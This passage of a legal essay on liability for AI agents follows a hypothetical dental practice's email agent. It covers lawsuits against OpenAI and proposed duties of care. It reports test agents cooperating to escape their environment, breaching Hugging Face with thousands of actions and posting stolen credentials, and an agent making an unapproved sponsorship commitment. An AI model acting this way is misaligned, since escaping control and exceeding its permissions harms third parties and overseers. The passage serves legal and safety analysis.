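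LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. Software cannot commit a legal wrong, and a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of why it acted, so the agent that called its own actions arguably unauthorised lends little support to the first allegation. LASST has a stronger argument based on what OpenAI's staff knew after 27 June. They had not foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, so LASST will probably need to show that knowledge of a more general danger is enough.

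LASST must also show that it lost money or property. It argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

California had opened its own formal investigation in August. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information that Attorney General Rob Bonta served on the same day that LASST sued. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand for transparency by 15 states.

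On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two legal theories. First, California alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law. According to Arntz, the state says OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not monitor the models' reasoning live in the relevant tests. Second, the state alleges public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares. California courts have extended nuisance law beyond smoke and noise to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. The nuisance theory would also let the state act without proving that any particular person's data had leaked, a point on which many private claims fail.

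California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint, so the court may have to examine much the same facts as in a negligence case. The state wants civil penalties, any profits from the alleged practices and an order requiring safer testing. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $44 million if each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face did. The order would probably matter more than either sum to a company of OpenAI's size.

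OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That might help show what was customary, but a whole industry can be careless. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint contradicts the last claim, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Mills reports that on the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. Both cases were at an early stage at the beginning of December 2026, and the allegations remain unproven.

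### What carries over to an ordinary deployer

The case provides little evidence about how often an email agent will attack somebody. A dental group does not ask its agent to break into anything, and the product it buys has safeguards that OpenAI removed for the tests. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

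It is more useful as an example of how an organisation handles warnings. A receptionist who notices the agent opening odd records needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs authority to switch it off. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff seem to have needed a reason to stop. Its new rule is a reasonable model: teams alerted to a serious warning are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the warning is false.

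By the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the people in charge did not yet understand that agents were cooperating to get out. The dental group would be taking a similar risk if it corrected Ruth's record and switched its agent back on without finding out why the agent had confused the two patients.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That statement is hard to assess because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight, but a claimant could still cite it to argue that earlier detection was feasible.

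A deployer should also avoid promising round-the-clock monitoring it does not provide, since California is suing OpenAI partly over an alleged promise of that kind.

### Harmful actions that look ordinary, and a notified breach in Spain

Suppose the dental agent cannot reach a patient who has missed two appointments, so it reports her missing through a form on a police website. A limit on the number of records or logins would not catch this, because agents routinely fill in web forms. A person or another program has to compare the form with the agent's task. The dental group could check a daily sample of the agent's actions this way, along with every message to an organisation it does not normally contact.

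In September 2026, an organisation in Spain reported the first personal data breach by an AI agent. An attacker apparently used the agent, but the duty to notify would be the same if the agent had leaked the data through its own error, because Article 33 depends on what happened to the data and the risk to people. The cause would matter later, when a court or regulator considered whether the organisation's security was appropriate.

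### Do faster attacks shorten the time for a response?

On 11 July, live credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a Hugging Face server first exposed its internal settings. The ICO thought a four-hour response would probably have saved Capita's data, but four hours would have been far too slow to protect these credentials.

Learned Hand's formula supports a faster response because each minute of delay now puts more data at risk, but the cost of the precaution also matters. Paying someone to watch a dental practice's alerts all night would cost far more than a program that halts the agent automatically. The law is therefore more likely to require small deployers to have automatic limits than staff who react within minutes.

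How quickly a person must respond also depends on what the agent can do before then. Under OpenAI's new system, sending a warning and assessing it could take half an hour each. In that hour, the dental agent would normally answer about 25 emails, but a hijacked agent with access to every record could open 3,600 of them. A practice can reasonably give its manager an hour to decide if its agent is limited to one patient at a time, but not if the agent has access to the whole database.

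Investigation can take longer, because people need time to work out whose data an agent disclosed, however quickly it did so, and the 72-hour rule allows for incomplete answers. A group that has stopped its agent within a minute can spend the next two days finding out exactly what to tell Ruth.

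## Proposed duties of care written for AI agents

Suppose Ruth sues because the dental group's AI agent emailed her medication list to someone with the same name. The recipient check was turned off, and a receptionist reviewed the email for only three seconds. A court would have to judge this under general rules that have no provisions specific to AI agents. Scholars, regulators and legislators have proposed more specific duties, and Ruth's chances of winning would vary considerably depending on which one applied.

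### Judging the agent as if it were a receptionist

Liability often depends on what somebody intended or knew, but software has no intentions in the human sense. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that this could give people who use AI undeserved immunity. They propose objective standards, which compare conduct with that of a reasonable person, regardless of what the actor was thinking. Where a rule requires intention, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies behind the program would then be liable.

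They argue that the law considers a person's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required states to prove a defendant's own state of mind before punishing online threats, because a stricter rule might deter lawful speech.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that people should not generally get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. This rule would help Ruth considerably, because the group would lose the advantage it gains in negligence law by using software instead of a receptionist. A court could easily conclude that a reasonable receptionist who found two patients with the same name would have compared the sender's address with both records.

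But the article also supports a weaker reading. In discussing defamation, Ayres and Balkin treat a language model as a possibly defective product and refuse to compare it to a careless journalist. Under that approach, Ruth would have to show somebody designed, tested or used the agent unreasonably. The comparison with a receptionist seems better for an agent that does a receptionist's job, because a court knows what the job requires. It is less useful for dangers that receptionists do not face, such as white text on a white background.

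In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose a set of factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. This would hardly affect Ruth's negligence claim, which does not depend on intention. It could matter in LASST's case against OpenAI, because LASST alleges that the agents acted "knowingly".

### A duty of loyalty

Ayres and Balkin would require the highest level of care when an AI program does the work of a fiduciary, someone, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first. Balkin argued in 2016 that digital companies owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they collect. The privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty, which would require companies to act in the best interests of people who entrust them with data. The Data Care Act, a bill first introduced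 in the US Senate in 2018, would have given online services duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality toward their users.

A duty of loyalty differs from a duty of care in that it concerns conflicts of interest rather than mistakes. Ruth's personal agent could compare pharmacies very carefully and still be disloyal if it chose the one that paid its provider a commission. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't loyally serve both its users and shareholders who profit from the users' data. This is a serious problem for a free, ad-funded agent, and less of one for an agent that users pay for.

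A duty of loyalty adds little in the case of the misdirected medication list, because the dental group gained nothing by sending it. The group is also the agent's user, so an agent loyal only to its user might help the group hide the mistake from Ruth. Ayres and Balkin avoid this problem by having the business owe the duty to its own clients and beneficiaries. A dentist already owes patients confidentiality, and using an agent should not weaken that duty.

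Duties of care are harder to define for personal agents, because loyalty to the user can conflict with other people's privacy. If Ruth asked her agent to search old messages for signs that a colleague is pregnant, a perfectly loyal agent would do it. Human trustees cannot break the law for their beneficiaries, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws too. That would rule out hacking into the colleague's mailbox, but Ruth may be entitled to search her own.

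A duty of loyalty to the user therefore needs to be paired with a duty to the other people whose data the agent handles. One version would bar the agent from using or passing on what others have shared in confidence, except where the task plainly calls for it. The agent could tell a restaurant about a friend's nut allergy but could not tell anyone about her miscarriage. This rule would be hard to apply in borderline cases, but it would give Ruth's friend some protection where the GDPR's household exemption leaves her with little.

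### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard". Despite its name, it tests how developers build an agent and its interface. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity, in which people act together when they intend to, their plans fit together, they respond to each other, they stay committed, and all of them know this. An agent can seem to meet these conditions, so people trust it like a colleague and supervise it less. Yao doesn't claim that software can actually meet them.

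The standard has four parts:

| Commitment | What the system must do | What happened with Ruth's list |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint verification gates | Describe a high-risk action and get a person's confirmation first | A receptionist confirmed, but saw only the draft |
| Epistemic transparency | Show sources and uncertainty when someone may rely on its advice | Nobody learned that two patients had matched |
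| Runtime grounding | Keep checking that the work still fits the user's goal | Nothing compared the record with the sender |
| Forensic logging | Keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, permissions and approvals | The log showed how the mistake happened |

An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, or has significant financial or legal consequences. Emailing someone's medication list qualifies. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code already ask for permission before technically risky steps, and wants agents to do the same before legally important ones.

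Yao's main argument for the standard is that judges and juries could apply it without understanding machine learning, because they would only need to check whether certain features existed. But an ineffective feature would also pass that check. The dental agent had an approval step, which a vendor could cite as proof of compliance. Yao accepts that users may get used to clicking "confirm", and Anthropic's experiment with approval requests suggests that this is a serious problem. A court should therefore also consider how well each feature worked, as the EU's Court of Justice requires for security measures.

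Yao would determine who is liable by using the log to classify the step that caused the harm. A court would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals connected that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent pursued that goal in a way he had never approved, by agreeing to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work and whose carelessness is generally not the client's responsibility. Under that comparison, liability would fall mainly on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such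 a commitment without asking.

The misdirected list belongs in the same category, since the agent was answering a patient as instructed. But the dental group set the goal, as the man in Davos did, and it also chose the agent's permissions. Being a user shouldn't exempt it from liability for decisions it made as a deployer.

Yao compares an agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it to an employee on a "frolic", meaning a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. This could reward a deployer whose agent strayed especially far. If the agent had sent Ruth's list to a newspaper for no reason connected with its work, the group would have a strong incentive to call itself a mere user, even though it had let the agent open all 40,000 records. Under the GDPR, the group would still have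 to prove that it was not responsible.

### Reading an agent's design as evidence of human fault

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts continue to treat AI agents as property and use an agent's observable characteristics as evidence about the people behind it. The agent's pursuit of goals would serve as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. They compare this to Roman law, which held a master liable for a slave's business dealings to the extent that the master had authorised them, although the slave had no legal personality.

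They add a graph that links everyone who contributed to the harm, so that a court can divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. In Ruth's case, the links would include the vendor's decision to let the agent search by name, the settings change that switched off the recipient check, and the approval screen that hid the record. This helps because the last person involved, here the receptionist, tends to get most of the blame.

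Safety features are the most reliable of the three proxies, because people chose them and usually left records of the choice. An agent's predictions are much weaker evidence. The agent might have generated a note that the address belonged to another patient without anyone at the group seeing it. That note would show foresight by the group only if the group read such notes or should have been monitoring them. An agent's persistence in pursuing a goal is likewise weak evidence of what its developer wanted.

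### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has written practical guidance instead of a new liability rule. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which reflects feedback from more than 60 companies, advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide to help businesses deploy agents responsibly.

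IMDA judges a planned use by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Autonomy, complicated tasks, exposure to outside systems and reliance on a vendor make harm more likely. Access to sensitive data, permission to change records and irreversible actions make it more severe. The dental agent has nearly all of these risk factors. IMDA's example of a hard-to-reverse action is an email to an outside party.

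IMDA prefers fixed access controls to written instructions telling an agent what not to do, so in the case of the misdirected list it would favour a database that rejected the mismatched request. It also recommends that no one be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, so a receptionist who cannot open clinical notes could not let the agent open them. Finally, it recommends that organisations monitor how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the agent, which would have exposed the three-second approvals.

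One of the framework's case studies concerns Dayos, a software company whose agent handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, with an audit every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and is not allowed to handle the rest.

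The approach is sensible, but Dayos includes requests for access in the automatic group because staff can reverse them. Withdrawing someone's access doesn't undo the disclosure of files they have already read. A two-week wait for an audit may also be far too long for personal data.

The framework is voluntary, but Ruth could cite it as evidence that better precautions were available. It is less helpful on how much precaution is enough. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain and lets each organisation decide how much it can tolerate, which here means the group would decide how much risk its patients should bear.

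### Bills and standards

Of two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025, one would expand AI developers' liability and the other would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from civil claims when a professional uses their AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model, including its known limitations. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

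If answering patients' emails counted as a professional service, the RISE Act could leave Ruth with a claim only against the dental group. The bill makes more sense for a dentist who uses AI to help read an X-ray, since the dentist can look at the same image and disagree. A dentist probably could not check an agent's choice of record in each of 200 emails a day.

The US standards body NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls for AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. These versions could gain some legal force through existing statutes. Ohio's safe harbour, for example, already recognises the catalogue, so a court there might consult the agent versions when deciding whether a company's security programme reasonably conformed to the catalogue.

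A new safe harbour for agents would work best if it rewarded controls that a company had tested, and if it ended when the company switched them off. It could also protect careful companies from punitive damages while still letting victims recover their losses. If victims couldn't recover them, Ruth would in effect be paying for the group's incentive to buy better software.

### Fault or strict liability

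Herbosch favours making developers strictly liable for harm their agents cause, except when the harm results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice or when the technology brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it. Deployers would be liable only for negligence, but the more they understood about the agent, the more care they would have to take. For a simple, well-explained tool, a deployer's liability would be close to strict. Ruth, who never chose the agent, could claim against both the developer and the deployer.

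How the vendor and the group split the loss would depend on what the vendor had told the group. If the vendor had warned that searches by name sometimes return the wrong patient, the group should have switched to patient numbers and would bear more of the loss. Vendors might then send customers hundreds of pages of warnings to shift liability onto them. IMDA's working group found it hard to say which risks the provider of a general-purpose agent should disclose, beyond the fact that the agent may act unpredictably. Courts could respond by giving weight only to warnings specific enough for the deployer to act on.

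The economic case for strict liability is that it affects whether people use a risky technology at all, as well as how carefully they use it. Suppose the dental group has installed the recipient check from the earlier example, and the agent saves the group $10,000 a year after all its costs. The remaining 0.2% annual risk of a full leak gives an expected loss of $12,000 a year.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
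|---|---|---|
| Group's yearly saving | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected compensation it pays | $0 | $12,000 |
| Group's expected gain or loss | +$10,000 | −$2,000 |
| Expected loss left with patients | $12,000 | $0 |

Under either negligence or strict liability, the group would pay for the check because it costs less than the harm it prevents. But under negligence, the group would also keep using an agent that does $2,000 more harm than good, since it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it would go back to receptionists, assuming for simplicity that they never leak anything.

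The result changes if other people benefit. If patients valued the faster replies at $5,000 a year but paid nothing extra, the agent would do $3,000 more good than harm, yet strict liability would still make the group give it up. This is the reason for Herbosch's second exception. Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the harm, so that victims are not left uncompensated while others benefit. This support suits medical research better than a dental practice's emails, because the group could charge patients for faster replies.

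Strict liability would also spare Ruth from proving carelessness, though she would still have to prove causation. Members of IMDA's group discussed making several companies in the chain liable at once, or requiring one to pay first and recover the rest from the others. In medical cases, some American courts use rules that can compensate people for a lost chance or despite uncertain causation, and Herbosch suggests extending these rules. Suppose there is a 40% chance that thieves who stole $5,000 from Ruth got her details from the dental group. She would receive nothing under the ordinary test, because the group's leak probably was not the source, but she would receive $2,000 under a proportional rule.

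In 2022 the European Commission proposed easing claimants' burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Herbosch thinks shifting the burden would at least encourage companies to keep better logs. The GDPR already gives European claimants much of this help in claims about personal data.

Some members of IMDA's group feared that strict liability would treat careful and careless companies alike. This concern seems overstated, because a company that takes good precautions should cause fewer losses and so pay less, even if it must pay whenever something goes wrong. They also feared that strict liability would deter companies from offering agents, because the harm could spread much further than from an ordinary defective product. This concern is more serious, and the group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer services, capping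 the amount, or cutting it off after one or two links in the chain of harm. A one-link limit might cover the patient whose list the agent sent, but not her employer if the leak later cost it money.

Insurance could make strict liability affordable. Among 1,000 practices with the same 0.2% risk, about two would suffer a full leak in an average year, at a total cost of $12 million. A premium of $12,000 per practice, plus the insurer's costs, would cover this. Yao suggests charging less for agents with the four recommended safeguards, and notes that the insurer HSB began offering AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. But the calculation assumes that leaks happen independently. If all 1,000 practices used the same agent, one faulty update could cause hundreds of claims in a week.

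The two systems differ most when harm is unforeseeable. Under negligence, victims bear such losses, though an unexpected act can still cause a foreseeable type of harm. IMDA's group gives the example of a company that might not expect its trading agent to steal from other people's accounts, but would expect that the agent could lose money. Some members saw a parallel with *Rylands v Fletcher*, the 1868 English case that made a landowner pay when water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Others did not want to class agents as dangerous things.

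The parallel seems more convincing for agents that break out of a test environment than for one that answers a dental practice's email. Even without it, there is a fairly strong case for strict liability when an agent sends a medical record to the wrong person, because the patient cannot take precautions, the type of harm is obvious in advance, and the practice can limit the harm and insure against it. Harms that spread unpredictably through many companies could stay under negligence, with easier rules of proof.

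### What the EU's product liability rules add

From 9 December 2026, the EU will apply a form of strict liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that the directive covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An agent that the dental group already uses would fall under the old rules until an update changed it substantially.

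A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Ruth's claim would be against the vendor as manufacturer, or against the model provider if its model was the defective part. The group would usually be liable only if it had built or substantially modified the agent.

But the directive compensates only certain kinds of damage, and a leak is not one of them. Its preamble states that privacy infringements do not by themselves give rise to liability, and that destroying or corrupting data is different from leaking it. Assuming that a defect in the agent caused the harm, the likely results are:

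| What happened | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The agent emailed Ruth's medication list to a stranger | No, not for the disclosure itself |
| Ruth developed a medically recognised psychological illness as a result | Possibly, for the illness |
| The agent recorded the wrong allergy and a dentist gave Ruth a harmful drug | Yes, for the injury |
| The agent deleted the practice's diary | No, because the practice used the data professionally |
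| Ruth's own agent deleted her family photos, and she had to pay to recover them | Yes, for the cost |

The exclusion for professional data broadened during the legislative process. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes. The final text excludes data with any professional use, so a self-employed translator who keeps client notes and private letters in one file may have no claim if an agent destroys it.

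Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists presumptions of defectiveness and duties to disclose evidence among the main changes. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

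A further presumption applies to very complex products when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the allergy example, Ruth could use the vendor's test results to argue that the agent had probably confused two patients, without having to explain what went wrong inside the language model.

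Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence. It would be hard to use for prompt injection, which developers have known about for years. A manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability to the victim on the grounds that an outsider exploited the defect. If an attacker's email led a defective agent to change Ruth's allergy record, the vendor could be liable for the whole of any resulting injury.

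The directive does not apply to a practice in Manchester. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the old European rules, and it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied over the internet. A patient in Manchester injured by an agent's mistake might therefore have to prove negligence, while a patient in Dublin with the same injury would not.
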